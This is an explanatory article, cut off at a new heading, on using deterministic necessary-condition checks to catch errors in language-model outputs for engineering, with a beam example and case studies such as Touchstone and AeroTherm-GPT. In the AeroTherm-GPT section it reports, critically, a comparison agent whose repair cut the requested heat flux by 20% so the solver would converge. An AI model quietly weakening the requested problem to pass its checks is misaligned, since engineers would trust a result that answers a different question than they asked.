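# Necessary-condition checks on language-model outputs in engineering: what they can and cannot guarantee

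## What a necessary-condition check is

A necessary-condition check is ordinary software that tests whether an output has a property every correct output must have. An engineer does the same thing by hand when adding up the support forces under a bridge and comparing the total with the bridge's weight. If the two differ, the calculation is wrong. Such checks have a new use because engineering teams now ask large language models (programs, trained on text, that answer written requests with text or code) to write network configurations, simulation inputs, optimisation models, hardware designs and software. The models' mistakes are often fluent and well formed, so they look like correct work. A quick check can reject some of them before anyone relies on them.

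Usually, a generator (a language model or an agent built on one) proposes an artefact, the engineering output the team wants. A deterministic program, which always returns the same verdict for the same artefact, then tests it. If the artefact passes, the workflow can let it through. If it fails, the workflow rejects it and, for example, tries again or calls a person.

*Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, 2026) describes Touchstone, a system of this kind for network operators. Operators may not want to send their configurations to an outside company's model, so Touchstone runs seven small language models on the operator's own machines. One of its tasks is to turn a plain sentence, such as "traffic from Barcelona can reach this block of network addresses", into a machine-readable rule. The check compares the places and addresses in the rule with those in the sentence, and an address that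 the operator never mentioned counts against the answer. Touchstone then combines the check's result with the degree of agreement among the seven models. If the combined score falls below a threshold, it sends the request to GPT-5.5, a much larger outside model, even if the answer passed the check. It includes any evidence of error from the check as a hint for the repair.

### What a failure proves and what a pass leaves open

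Write P(x, y) for "artefact y is correct for request x", and Q(x, y) for "y passes the check for request x". Then Q is a necessary-condition check when, for every request and every artefact,

P(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y).

A necessary-condition check is one that every correct artefact passes. Masood and Nofal use the same definition but add an argument for the current state of the network, which some checks need. They also rule out any check that relies on a reference answer, a language model or a learned verifier.

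By definition, an artefact that fails the check is not correct (¬Q ⇒ ¬P). One failure is enough to establish this, even if nobody knows the right answer. Every correct artefact passes, but any number of wrong ones may pass too, so passing does not prove that an artefact is correct. Masood and Nofal write that a passing candidate has only "survived refutation".

A program that accepts every artefact is a valid necessary-condition check, since every correct artefact passes, but it is worthless because every wrong one passes too. The definition guarantees only that a rejected artefact is wrong. The value of a pass depends on how many wrong artefacts the check accepts, which a team has to measure. Adding a second necessary condition preserves the guarantee, because a correct artefact meets both, and it can only reduce the number of wrong artefacts that pass.

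A sufficient check satisfies the reverse implication:

Q(x, y) ⇒ P(x, y).

Only correct artefacts pass a sufficient check, so a pass proves correctness. A failure may be little evidence of an error, since even a program that rejects everything meets this definition. Correctness here means meeting a specification, the formal statement of what somebody wants, so an artefact can pass and still not do what they want if the specification is wrong.

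Some tasks come with a sufficient check. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes describing what a task should accomplish from describing how to verify its result, and gives the equation x³ − x = 0 as a case where the two descriptions coincide. If the request is for a root, substituting the answer back into the equation is enough to verify it. If the request is for all the roots, the same test is necessary but not sufficient. The answer "0 and 1" passes because both values satisfy the equation, but it omits −1. A small change in the request can therefore make a sufficient check insufficient, even if the code stays the same.

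### A beam with the wrong supports

Take a beam that spans 6 m and carries a uniform load of 12 kN on every metre, 72 kN in all. It is simply supported: each end rests on a support that holds it up but leaves it free to rotate. (For brevity, call both supports pinned.) The engineer wants the maximum bending moment, which largely decides how strong the beam has to be. With w for the load per metre and L for the span, the bending moment at a distance x from the left end is

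M(x) = wx(L − x)/2.

This is zero at both ends and greatest in the middle, where it equals wL²/8 = 54 kN·m.

Now suppose the generator treats both ends as fixed, as if they were built rigidly into walls. The standard formula for that beam gives a maximum moment of wL²/12 = 36 kN·m, at the supports. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula is for a different beam, and the reported maximum is a third below the true one. An engineer who followed the whole moment diagram would make a larger error, because the fixed-end solution gives a moment of only 18 kN·m at midspan, where the actual beam must carry 54 kN·m.

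The table shows what five reasonable checks would return for the wrong answer.

| Condition | Correct beam | Generator's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moment has units of force times length | kN·m | kN·m | pass |
| Reactions and moments are symmetric about midspan | yes | yes | pass |
| The two reactions add up to the load of 72 kN | 36 + 36 kN | 36 + 36 kN | pass |
| The moment diagram bends as the load requires, M″ = −w | yes | yes | pass |
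| The moment is zero at a pinned support | 0 | −36 kN·m | fail |

All five conditions are necessary. The first four have no power against this particular mistake, and the algebra explains why. The generator's moment diagram is

M(x) = wx(L − x)/2 − wL²/12,

which is the correct diagram shifted down by a constant 36 kN·m. The shift leaves the shape alone, so any test of slopes or curvature returns the same result for both beams. It leaves the reactions alone too. Nor would it help to balance the moments on the whole beam, because the two spurious end moments are equal and opposite and cancel. A team could add equilibrium tests all afternoon and still accept 36 kN·m. The error shows up only in a test that fixes the value of the moment at some point, and the pinned supports are where the request supplies such a value.

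The last check works only if the generator reports the moment at the supports. If the artefact is the single line "maximum moment 36 kN·m", the script has nothing to compare with zero. Whoever designs the workflow has to ask for the moment diagram as well as the answer, so the choice of checks partly determines what the artefact must contain.

Adding the end-moment test to the first three would still not make a pass conclusive. An answer could have correct units, correct reactions, zero moment at both ends and a symmetric diagram, and so pass all four tests, yet be wrong because the diagram peaks at wL²/10, or 43.2 kN·m. The two necessary conditions in the last two rows of the table are sufficient together, though neither is sufficient alone, because only the correct diagram has M″ = −w along the whole span and equals zero at both ends. This holds for a simply supported beam of 6 m under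 12 kN per metre. If the client's beam is really 7 m long, the check will pass the wrong design.

### When the rejection is the mistake

The guarantee about failures holds only if the condition really is necessary and the code really tests it. Both can go wrong.

Symmetry is a necessary condition for the beam above because the load is uniform and the supports match. If the load were instead a single weight of 72 kN placed 2 m from the left end, the correct reactions would be 48 and 24 kN, and a script that still tested for symmetry would reject every correct answer. Engineers tend to carry rules of this kind from job to job and can easily forget the assumptions that made them valid.

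Other conditions hold for nearly all correct artefacts, but not every one. One of Touchstone's tests for translated requests requires the number of rules in the output to roughly match the number of requirements in the text. This helps catch a model that has dropped half of the request. But a count of clauses in ordinary English is an estimate, and a correct translation of an oddly phrased request could fall outside the tolerance. Masood and Nofal call for every condition to give valid grounds for rejection, and on a strict reading this one does not. In practice, Touchstone lets a defect lower the confidence score, which seems the right use for the test because a failure is evidence of an error but not proof.

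Coding mistakes can also make a check reject correct answers. Numerical software may return an end moment of 0.0000001 kN·m where theory gives zero, and a script that demands exact equality will reject a correct beam. A script that counts upward forces as positive will reject a correct answer from a generator that counts them as negative. Mistakes that make the check too lenient don't affect the guarantee about rejections. If a programmer sets the tolerance on the end moment at 50 kN·m, the check will accept the incorrect fixed-end answer, but any answer it rejects will still be wrong.

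Engineers are likely to discover wrong rejections sooner than wrong acceptances. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978), in a survey of reliability in computer design, observed that people soon notice and repair a faulty check that reports nonexistent errors, but not one that misses real errors. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, similarly noted that engineers can use a log of rejections to find the spurious ones afterwards, while wrong acceptances are harder to locate. This assumes that somebody reads the log. If a workflow automatically sends every rejected artefact to a larger model, engineers may not notice the false alarms, which only add to the bill for that model. Masood and Nofal deal with this by counting, on development examples, both the correct candidates that a check rejects and the wrong ones that it passes.

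Different authors use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. Masood and Nofal say that each condition must be a "sound refuter", meaning that its rejections are justified (P ⇒ Q). Logicians call a proof system sound when it proves only true statements, which for a check means that its acceptances are justified (Q ⇒ P). In their vocabulary, P ⇒ Q is closer to completeness, because every correct artefact passes. The end-moment test for the beam is therefore sound in Masood and Nofal's sense, but complete and unsound in the logicians' sense. The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" avoid this ambiguity. A reader who sees "a sound checker" in a paper or a vendor's manual should find out whether the author means that its rejections or its acceptances are justified.

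### Where the idea comes from

Programmers dealt with the gap between passing a test and being correct long before language models. In 1974, *A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery* (Horning, Lauer and colleagues) described a way to structure programs so that they could detect software errors and recover from them. The best-known form of the idea is the recovery block, which Randell and Xu trace to a 1975 paper in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (2025). Earlier designers of reliable computers had mostly worried about components breaking, but Randell wanted to cope with mistakes that remained in the design (*System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, 1978 reprint).

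A recovery block holds several programs for the same job and one acceptance test, a logical expression over the results. The computer runs the first program and evaluates the test. If the test fails, or the program crashes or exceeds its time limit, the computer restores every changed variable to its earlier value and runs the next program. If none passes, the whole block counts as failed, and recovery starts again one level further out. Replacing the programs with a language model gives very nearly the modern loop of generating, checking and trying again. An important difference is that the designers of recovery blocks wanted programs that failed independently of one another, whereas a model's second attempt may repeat the systematic error in its first.

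The acceptance test was explicitly weaker than a test of correctness. Melliar-Smith gives the example of a program that sorts numbers. A full test would establish that the result is in order and contains exactly the original items. To avoid the work of checking the second part, the acceptance test checks only that the result is in order and that the sum of the items is unchanged. A correct sort always passes, but so does a faulty program that turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2, because the result is in order and still adds up to 6.

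Randell and colleagues called this lower standard "acceptability". They settled for it partly because of cost, but also because a specification may refer to facts that the computer does not hold. Their example is a stock-control program that receives valid but incorrect data. No internal test can establish that the figures match the stock on the shelves. Melliar-Smith doubted that acceptability would be strict enough for systems that need very high reliability.

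Elaine Weyuker approached the matter from the tester's side in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). Testing normally presupposes an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right. Many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use, often because people wrote the program to find an answer they did not have. Weyuker pointed out that the tester may still have a partial oracle, and so be able to recognise certain results as wrong without knowing the right one. In the fixed-end beam example, an engineer can see, without working out the 54 kN·m, that a moment of 36 kN·m at a pinned support is impossible.

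Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, asked for more than acceptability. Their checker is a program that takes another program and one input, may run that program on other inputs it chooses, and returns a verdict of "correct" or "buggy". The course notes *Lecture 10* give two conditions. If the program is right on every input, the checker must answer "correct". If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must answer "buggy" with overwhelming probability. Either verdict is allowed when the program is right on the given input but wrong on another. A verdict of "buggy" therefore means that the program is wrong on some input, though its output on the given one may be right. Because a wrong output has only a small probability of receiving a verdict of "correct", the checker is very nearly a sufficient check.

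A checker could trivially meet both conditions by running a second program that is known to be right and comparing the answers, so the theory also requires a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem. Running the same program twice does not qualify, because although it may expose a temporary hardware fault, a bug will produce the same wrong answer both times. The definition also requires the problem to have an exact mathematical statement. Sorting has one, and so does the beam once somebody has written down its span, load and supports. A request to "design a network that copes well with failures" has none until an engineer decides which failures count and what coping means.

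## How checks are derived from an engineering task

To derive checks for a task, an engineer looks for facts that hold for every correct artefact and that a program can test without knowing the right answer. Among the five checks on the beam, the units check came from the kind of quantity the client wants, the equilibrium check from statics, and the zero end moment check from the word "pinned" in the request. The source of a fact largely determines which mistakes it can expose.

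### Form and units

The easiest facts to check concern the output's form. Downstream software requires certain fields, with numbers in some and text in others, and a schema lists these requirements. A schema check rejects a configuration that lacks a port number or has the word "ten" where a number belongs, but it accepts one with the wrong port number.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the difference between valid and correct output in agents that turn customers' requests into orders in JSON, a common text format for structured data. When the software forced outputs to fit the schema, every order from Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, was valid, but only 2.0% had the right meaning. GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest model compared, also reached 100% validity and got 81.3% right. The schema check can't fail in this mode, so passing it is no evidence that an order is correct. *The Structured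 Output Benchmark* (2026) found a similar gap on other material. Nearly all models could produce valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% on text and 23.7% on audio.

A unit check tests whether the units in a calculation are consistent. In *Decidable By Construction* (2026), a programmer declares that a mass is in kilograms and a velocity in metres per second, and the compiler infers the units of each expression from these declarations. If a program computes the force residual F − ma with a velocity in place of the acceleration, the compiler rejects it. The check does not detect wrong numerical factors. F − 2ma has consistent units, and so does the beam formula with a 12 in place of the 8. Torque and energy both come out in newton-metres, so a program that uses one in place of the other can still pass.

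Some mismatches need a person to settle them. The tool in *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026), which works on the equations behind physical simulations, reports a severe modelling error when two terms of a sum have different dimensions. If the dimensions agree but the terms' reference scales differ, the tool stops and the user has to decide what to do.

The value of a unit check also depends on how often the generator gets units wrong. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes agents that search for dimensionless scaling laws. Letting the model revise its answer after a dimensional check raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15.0 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.0 for GPT-5 mini, which presumably made few such errors. The checker relied on a language model and on retrieved records, so its rejections were less reliable than a compiler's. In one test case, all the initial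 dimensions were correct, but six trials failed because of the checker's own corrections and citations.

### Conditions taken from the request

A configuration can have the correct format and units but describe the wrong building. To catch this error, a program has to compare the configuration with the request.

Grounding requires every name and number in the artefact to come from the request or from other data that the generator is allowed to use. Coverage requires everything in the request to have a counterpart in the artefact. Suppose an operator writes that Barcelona can reach network A and Paris can reach network B. An output that connects Barcelona to network C fails the grounding test, and an output with only the Barcelona rule fails the coverage test. An output that connects Barcelona to B and Paris to A passes both tests because it has the right names and the right number of rules,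 even though both rules are wrong.

A program must find the names and numbers before it can compare them, and it will miss some. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, measured detection rates for a system that drafts damage reports for medical devices. Pattern matching on structured items such as dates and identifiers caught 83% of the invented ones and 90% of the missing ones. For free-text statements, the system had to use a learned similarity measure, and the rates fell to 72% and 65%. The matcher must also treat 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, or it will reject correct reports.

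A round-trip check converts the artefact back into what it was made from and compares the result with the original. For example, lossless file compression has failed if unpacking the file does not return the original. An ordinary program does the unpacking, and passing this check is also sufficient to show that the compression worked. Other conversions discard information, so many wrong artefacts can convert back to the same original and pass the check.

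If the return conversion needs a language model, the result is harder to interpret. The method in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a sentence into a formula, the formula back into a sentence, and that sentence into a second formula, then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If the first step turns "at most 200" into "at least 200" and the later steps are accurate, the formulas match and the check passes despite the error. An error in translating the formula back can also make a correct formula fail, so agreement isn't strictly necessary for correctness. The paper treats it as necessary but not sufficient, and adds a separate check on the language.

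The method has some empirical basis. *claimcheck* (2026), which reviews earlier work of this kind, traces it to 2022, when Wu and colleagues observed that OpenAI's Codex translated formal mathematics into English far more reliably than the reverse. It also cites a comparison on hand-labelled formal statements in which the round trip scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses, while the other method scored 0.85.

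### Physics and execution

Physical laws supply conditions that the request need not mention. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes an agent that runs simulations of materials, including mixtures that separate into two phases. No material enters or leaves, so the total composition must stay constant, and the system rejects a run if the total drifts by more than one part in 100,000. This catches a solver that has not converged, but it would not catch a run that started from the wrong mixture, since a wrong total can stay constant too. A second test is whether the extreme compositions approach their known equilibrium values by the end of the process, as they should. Limiting cases like this one add information that conservation lacks, but only if the simulation runs long enough to reach the limit. *AutoMOOSE* lists too short a run as one reason a related test of the growth rate of crystal grains may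 fail.

A power balance can't detect an error that changes both powers by the same factor. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) tests models of devices that convert electrical power into mechanical power. The converter neither stores nor dissipates energy, so the two powers must be equal, and a model fails if their ratio differs from one by more than 1%. In a simple motor, voltage is a constant K times speed, and torque is K times current. Electrical power (voltage times current) and mechanical power (torque times speed) therefore both equal K × speed × current. A model fails if the values it uses for K in the two equations differ by more than 1%. If it uses the same wrong value in both, K cancels from the ratio and the model passes, even if K is ten times too large.

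*PhysCodeBench* (2026) attaches 436 executable assertions to 200 simulated scenes. It describes its checks for friction and other processes that lose energy as necessary rather than sufficient. A simulation can pass them without showing the requested scene.

Most teams will also run the artefact. If a solver stops because the input names a boundary that does not exist, the input is wrong. A missing library or a short time limit can also stop a correct program, so the script should tell these cases apart. If the run finishes, the solver has accepted the input, but the input may still describe the wrong problem. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026), 41–60% of the runnable inputs from three language models encoded a different problem from the intended one. Running a program on test cases with known outputs is a much stronger check, but somebody has to know those outputs,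 and the program can still fail on every input outside the tests.

### How outputs must change when inputs change

A check can also compare several outputs with one another. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how an output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a particular way. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed testing with such rules in 1998, as Terragni recounts in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The example there is squaring. A tester may not know the square of some awkward number, but x and −x must have the same one. In general, if two inputs stand in a relation R_i, their outputs must stand in a relation R_o:

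R_i ⇒ R_o.

The tester runs the program on one input, transforms the input, runs the program again and compares the results. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer at any step, so one relation can be used for many automatically generated tests. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also stresses this advantage.

This works only if the artefact takes inputs, as a script that computes the moment from the load and the span does and the bare answer "36 kN·m" does not. A script that uses the formula for the wrong supports would still pass the obvious tests, because doubling the load doubles both wL²/12 and wL²/8.

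Optimisation models are better suited to such checks. An optimisation model states a goal and a set of limits, and a solver finds the cheapest or most profitable plan. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, derived metamorphic relations for these models from the mathematics of optimisation, so that a violation proves an error. Suppose a firm must move at least 100 tonnes as cheaply as possible, a van trip costs $10 and carries 2 tonnes, and a truck trip costs $30 and carries 5. The best plan is 50 van trips for $500. Someone who doesn't know this can still state that requiring more tonnes can't lower the minimum cost, that raising the price of a van trip can't lower it either, and that the minimum cost must be zero if nothing needs to be moved. If the generator has written "maximise" instead of "minimise", the model fails the last check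 because the solver can increase costs without limit.

If the generator enters the van's load as 20 tonnes instead of 2, the model gives an answer of 5 trips for $50. It still passes all three tests, because it behaves just as a correct model would for bigger vans. Li and Hai prove that, without a reference formulation, none of their tests that vary a single number can detect an error of this type. An exchange test can detect it by swapping the figures for the two vehicles, so that a truck trip now costs $10 and carries 2 tonnes. This only swaps the vehicles' names, so the lowest cost must stay the same. In the faulty model it rises from $50 to $60, because the factor of ten now applies to a vehicle that costs $30 a trip and carries 5 tonnes.

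Li and Hai ran their tests on 326 correct models and 6,947 copies with one planted error each. The tests rejected none of the correct models. They caught 56.1% of the errors in a core group that included missing limits and reversed inequalities, and 38.8% of the factor-of-ten errors, nearly all through exchanges. They also caught 40.4% of the 1,321 faulty models that still gave the right optimal value and so would have passed a comparison with the known answer.

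For comparison, Li and Hai reimplemented an earlier heuristic that cuts a limit to a thousandth of its value and flags the model if the optimum moves by less than 5%. It flagged 54.9% of the correct models. A limit on truck trips would trigger it in the example above, because the cheapest plan uses no trucks, so cutting the limit doesn't change the optimum.

The results were weaker without the benchmark's reference formulations. To find a missing limit, the test sets that limit to zero and checks whether the problem becomes unsolvable, but the tester needs a correct formulation to know that this should happen. When the tester had only the candidate model and the roles of the numbers in the text, the detection rate for missing limits fell from 42.9% to zero.

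The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that the tester knows what each number in the request is for. In deployment, a language model labels each number, for example as a budget or a requirement. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 optimization models whose optimal value was right. Li and Hai reviewed these flags and attributed 76.8% of them to labelling mistakes. A filter that skips a test when the label disagrees with how the optimization model uses the number cut the 155 flags to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

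Relations for ordinary language are even less reliable. Terragni's group applied them directly to language models, for instance by paraphrasing a question and expecting the same answer. About 62% of the 937 violations they examined by hand were real faults. False alarms can occur because a paraphrase can change the meaning, or because two different answers can both be acceptable.

### Touchstone on four network tasks

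Touchstone, a system Masood and Nofal published in September 2026, applies several of these conditions to network operations and reports how each performed. Two of its four tasks concern requirements in plain English. In intent translation, the small models turn the requirements into machine-readable rules, and the check tests grounding and coverage. In conflict detection, the models decide whether a list of requirements contradicts itself. The check extracts each pair of location and network address, records whether the sentence permits or denies the connection, and looks for a pair whose connection is both permitted and denied.

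In log parsing, the models turn a line from a system log, such as a record of a failed login, into a template with wildcards in place of the user name, the address and other variable parts. The template passes the check if filling in its wildcards can reproduce the original line. In the fourth task, the models write a Python function that returns the routes between computers, and the check runs the function on test networks. The checks for the first three tasks are programs of 28 to 49 lines.

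The seven models come from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families and have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Touchstone first measures their accuracy on 100 to 150 examples of each task and gives model m the voting weight

w_m = max(0.02, acc_m − chance)^1.5.

Here acc_m is the model's accuracy and chance is the score from guessing, which is 0.5 for conflict detection and 0 for the open-ended tasks. The exponent favours stronger models. On conflict detection, a model with 84% accuracy would get a weight of 0.198 and one with 60% accuracy a weight of 0.032, so the first could outvote six models like the second.

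Touchstone selects the answer with the most weight and uses that answer's share of the total weight as the confidence score. It releases the answer if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise escalates the request to GPT-5.5. In the example just given, the strong model's answer would win with only 51% of the weight, so the request would go to GPT-5.5.

Touchstone applies the check at a different point in each task. In log parsing, the check removes templates that cannot regenerate the log line. In conflict detection, a contradiction overrides the vote and sets the confidence to 1. In intent translation, Touchstone votes on each rule separately and combines those that receive at least half of the weight. The combined set may be incoherent, so Touchstone compares it with the best complete answer from a single model and keeps whichever scores higher on the check. Any remaining defects lower the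 confidence. For routing code, Touchstone takes no vote and sets the confidence to 1 if any function passes the tests and to 0 otherwise.

The table gives the results in per cent. The last column gives the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Masood and Nofal call the false-accept rate.

| Task | Cases | Best small model | GPT-5.5 alone | Touchstone | Escalated | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
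| Conflict detection | 500 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 16 | 0.0 |
| Intent translation | 500 | 74.0 | 99.2 | 93.8 | 17 | 5.6 |
| Log parsing, OpenSSH | 300 | 74.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 37 | 27.7 |
| Log parsing, HDFS | 300 | 86.3 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 7 | 14.4 |
| Log parsing, Proxifier | 300 | 65.0 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 42 | 30.0 |
| Routing code | 8 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75 | not given |
| TeleQnA (no check) | 500 | 78.0 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 16 | none |

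The rates for log parsing are high because the check rejects only templates whose fixed text does not fit the line. A template made entirely of wildcards can regenerate almost any line, and an exact copy of the line, with no wildcards, regenerates it too. The task calls for a wildcard in place of each network address, so a second test could reject any template that still contains an address, which would exclude many exact copies. Templates with too many wildcards are harder to exclude because a single line does not show which of its words stay the same from one event to the next. Masood and Nofal acknowledge that much of Touchstone's accuracy on the OpenSSH and Proxifier logs comes from GPT-5.5.

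The 14.4% false-accept rate on the HDFS logs is too high to describe the answers that Touchstone released. Touchstone answered about 279 of the 300 lines locally, so that rate would mean about 40 wrong answers, but the final accuracy of 91.7% means only 25 of the 300 were wrong. The figures are consistent if the rate describes the winning templates before the confidence threshold was applied. About 43 of the 300 would then have been wrong, and sending 21 lines to GPT-5.5 could have corrected at most 21 of them, leaving at least 22 errors. To judge how far to trust a released answer, a reader needs the rate after the threshold, which for HDFS must be lower than the one in the table.

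Conflict detection has a similar puzzle. Touchstone made seven errors, even though its false-accept rate is 0% and GPT-5.5 answered all 500 questions correctly on its own. Unless GPT-5.5 failed on escalated questions that it had got right before, all seven errors were among the 420 or so questions that Touchstone answered locally. The 0% probably covers only the contradictions that the check found. In those cases the answer has to be "conflict", and Touchstone made no mistakes. When the check finds no contradiction, the vote decides, and an answer with 60% of the weighted vote can be wrong. The error rate over all the local answers would then be about 1.7%. The language models are unnecessary for the contradictions that the check finds, because 43 lines of ordinary code already determine the answer from the request.

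In intent translation, comparing the number of rules with the number of clauses is only a heuristic, and its tolerance is hard to set. A sentence such as "Barcelona and Paris can each reach this network" has one clause but needs two rules, so a check that requires equal numbers would reject the correct translation. A looser tolerance avoids this but may accept a translation that drops one requirement out of ten.

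The routing task has the strongest check but the least evidence, with only eight cases. Together, the small models solved two, and Touchstone escalated the other six. The check also does not fit well with Masood and Nofal's rule that a check should not use a reference answer, because their sample test compares the function's output with the correct routes for a small network. An operator would have to work out those routes first.

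TeleQnA, a set of multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, is the control. A wrong option is as well formed as the right one, so Masood and Nofal found nothing to check. Touchstone sent 16% of the questions to GPT-5.5 and scored 78.2%, barely above the best small model's 78.0%. Masood and Nofal conclude that voting and escalation cannot match the large model unless the task has a check, and they advise operators to keep only checkable tasks on their own machines.

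The control is only weak evidence for this. GPT-5.5 beat the best small model by just 6 points on TeleQnA, compared with 16 on conflict detection, so escalation could help less there anyway. The TeleQnA questions also differ from the network tasks in many ways besides the lack of a check. Running the same network tasks with the checks switched off would be a more direct test.

### Ordered gates in AeroTherm-GPT

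Many engineering artefacts need several checks at once. Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AeroTherm-GPT*, describe a system that writes heat-flow simulations for the thermal shields of hypersonic vehicles. It accepts a simulation package a only if

Ready(a) = v₁(a) × v₂(a) × … × v_M(a) = 1,

where each validator v returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A single zero makes the product zero. If each validator tests a necessary condition, the product does as well.

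Wrong rejections add up across validators. If each of 14 validators wrongly rejected 1% of correct packages, independently of the others, about 87% of correct packages (0.99¹⁴) would pass them all. A similar problem occurs in AeroTherm-GPT, where 3.1% of all tasks fail because the physical bounds are too tight for extreme heating.

The gates run in a fixed order: units, physics, numerical stability, execution and finally an audit of the records. The order makes no difference to whether a package passes all of them, but the later tests may be meaningless if an earlier one has failed. The stability gate, for example, computes the Fourier number

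Fo = kΔt/(ρc_pΔx²)

from the conductivity k, the density ρ, the specific heat c_p, the time step Δt and the grid spacing Δx, and requires it to be at most 1/2. If k is in the wrong units, so is the verdict on the time step. The limit of 1/2 itself belongs to explicit methods, which compute each time step directly from the last. A correct program that uses an implicit method can safely exceed it, so for such a program the condition is not necessary.

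In a case study, Qiao and colleagues deliberately changed a conductivity in a materials table from 21.5 to 2,150 W/(m·K). The Fourier number was 43, the solver diverged, and four gates failed. The later gates ran even though the system's own rule was to stop after the first failure. The unit gate caught the error because 2,150 lies outside the range of 10 to 30 set for this material, so it tests plausibility more than units. An incorrect value of 12 would have passed, and a new material with a conductivity of 35 would fail unless somebody widened the range.

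AeroTherm-GPT repaired the units first, and all the gates then passed. A comparison version started from the solver's failure and used up eight repairs without finding the cause. Its fifth repair cut the heat flux by 20%, from the requested 800 kW/m² to 640 kW/m², to help the solver converge. The repair failed, but success would have been worse, because the simulation would have solved an easier problem than the one requested. The conditions on units, physics and stability that Qiao and colleagues state hold at both values, but a grounding test on the heat flux would reject the change.

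*GranularGPT* (2026), a system that simulates granular materials, checks the description of a simulation for physical consistency and a stable time step before it generates any solver commands. It corrects only isolated faults, using predefined rules. If a repair would need a new physical assumption, for example because the geometry is missing, it reports an unresolved error.

On the benchmark, 88.7% of AeroTherm-GPT's simulation packages passed all the gates. When Qiao and colleagues compared the results with a reference solver, the score was 84.7%. If both figures describe the same packages, at least 4 in every 100 passed every gate but were wrong.

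### Three layers for structural design

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework…* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a design system that groups its checks by where an error might enter. The first layer tests the finite-element software, which calculates forces and deflections by dividing a structure into small pieces. Its results on ten standard problems must agree with textbook formulas to within 1% or with independent software to within 2–3%. Agreement shows that the software solves the models it receives, but not that they are the right models.

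The second layer checks the model that the generator has built. The model must have at least one node (a point where pieces meet), at least one fixed degree of freedom and a correctly applied load. A degree of freedom is one way in which a node can move, and a support fixes some of them. The first two tests are very weak. A structure in two disconnected halves would pass the first. A beam in a plane needs at least three fixed degrees of freedom to stay in place, but a model with only one would pass the second test, even though the beam could still slide or swing away. Requiring three would still be a necessary condition for such a beam and would reject more faulty models.

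Checking against either number would not detect the wrong supports on the beam from the earlier example. The correct beam has three or four fixed degrees of freedom, depending on whether one end can slide, and the beam with built-in ends has six. The mistake adds restraints, and a test for a minimum only detects when there are too few of them.

The third layer compares the results with limits from the building code, such as a maximum deflection of 1/250 of the span for a simply supported beam. Modelling the wrong supports makes the design more likely to pass, because the deflection calculated with built-in ends is a fifth of the true one. The largest calculated moment is also too low, at 36 kN·m instead of 54, so a beam that just met the stress limit in the calculation would exceed it by 50% once built.

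Luo and colleagues' system gives the user a chance to catch this error before the analysis, when it draws the structure with its supports and loads and prompts the user to confirm it. In the experiments, however, a script supplied default responses in place of the user. Over 44 design cases, the share of runs that met the code rose from 56.8% to 98.6% when the system could repair its designs after a failure, but the code checker that guided the repairs was also used to evaluate the results. The experiments therefore show that the system can satisfy its third layer, but not how often an engineer looking at the drawing would notice that the supports were wrong.

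## How likely a passing output is to be correct

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 beam calculations, of which 800 are correct. A necessary-condition check passes all 800 and also passes 60 of the 200 wrong ones. An engineer who picks one of the 860 passing calculations at random has a 93% chance of getting a correct one, compared with 80% without the check.

Three quantities determine this result. The generator's accuracy, p, is the share of its artefacts that are correct (here 0.8). The pass rate of correct artefacts, t, is 1 for any check that really tests a necessary condition. The false-pass rate, f, is the share of wrong artefacts that pass (here 60 out of 200, or 0.3). Correct artefacts that pass make up a share tp of everything the generator produces, and wrong ones that pass make up f(1 − p). Therefore

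P(correct | pass) = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The residual error rate, r, is the share of passing artefacts that are wrong:

r = f(1 − p) / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The table applies one check, with t = 1 and f = 0.3, to three generators.

| Accuracy p | Wrong before the check | Correct among those that pass | Residual error rate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 93% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 98% | 1.6% |

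Most of the difference between the rows comes from the generator, so a vendor can truthfully advertise that 98% of passing outputs are correct even if the check misses almost a third of the errors. The same formula gives the f a team needs to reach a target r. For an r of 1%, f can be at most about 4% if the generator is 80% accurate, or about 19% if it is 95% accurate.

The formula gives an average over the mix of tasks that produced p, and a passing output on a hard task is less likely to be correct than that average. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, estimated the formula's inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests. About 58% of the problems were easy for the model, which solved them 87% of the time. It solved the remaining, hard problems 13% of the time. The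 tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these figures, 84% of all passing programs would be correct. If the tests miss the same quarter in both groups, the share is 96% for the easy problems and 37% for the hard ones.

### Two error rates that share a name

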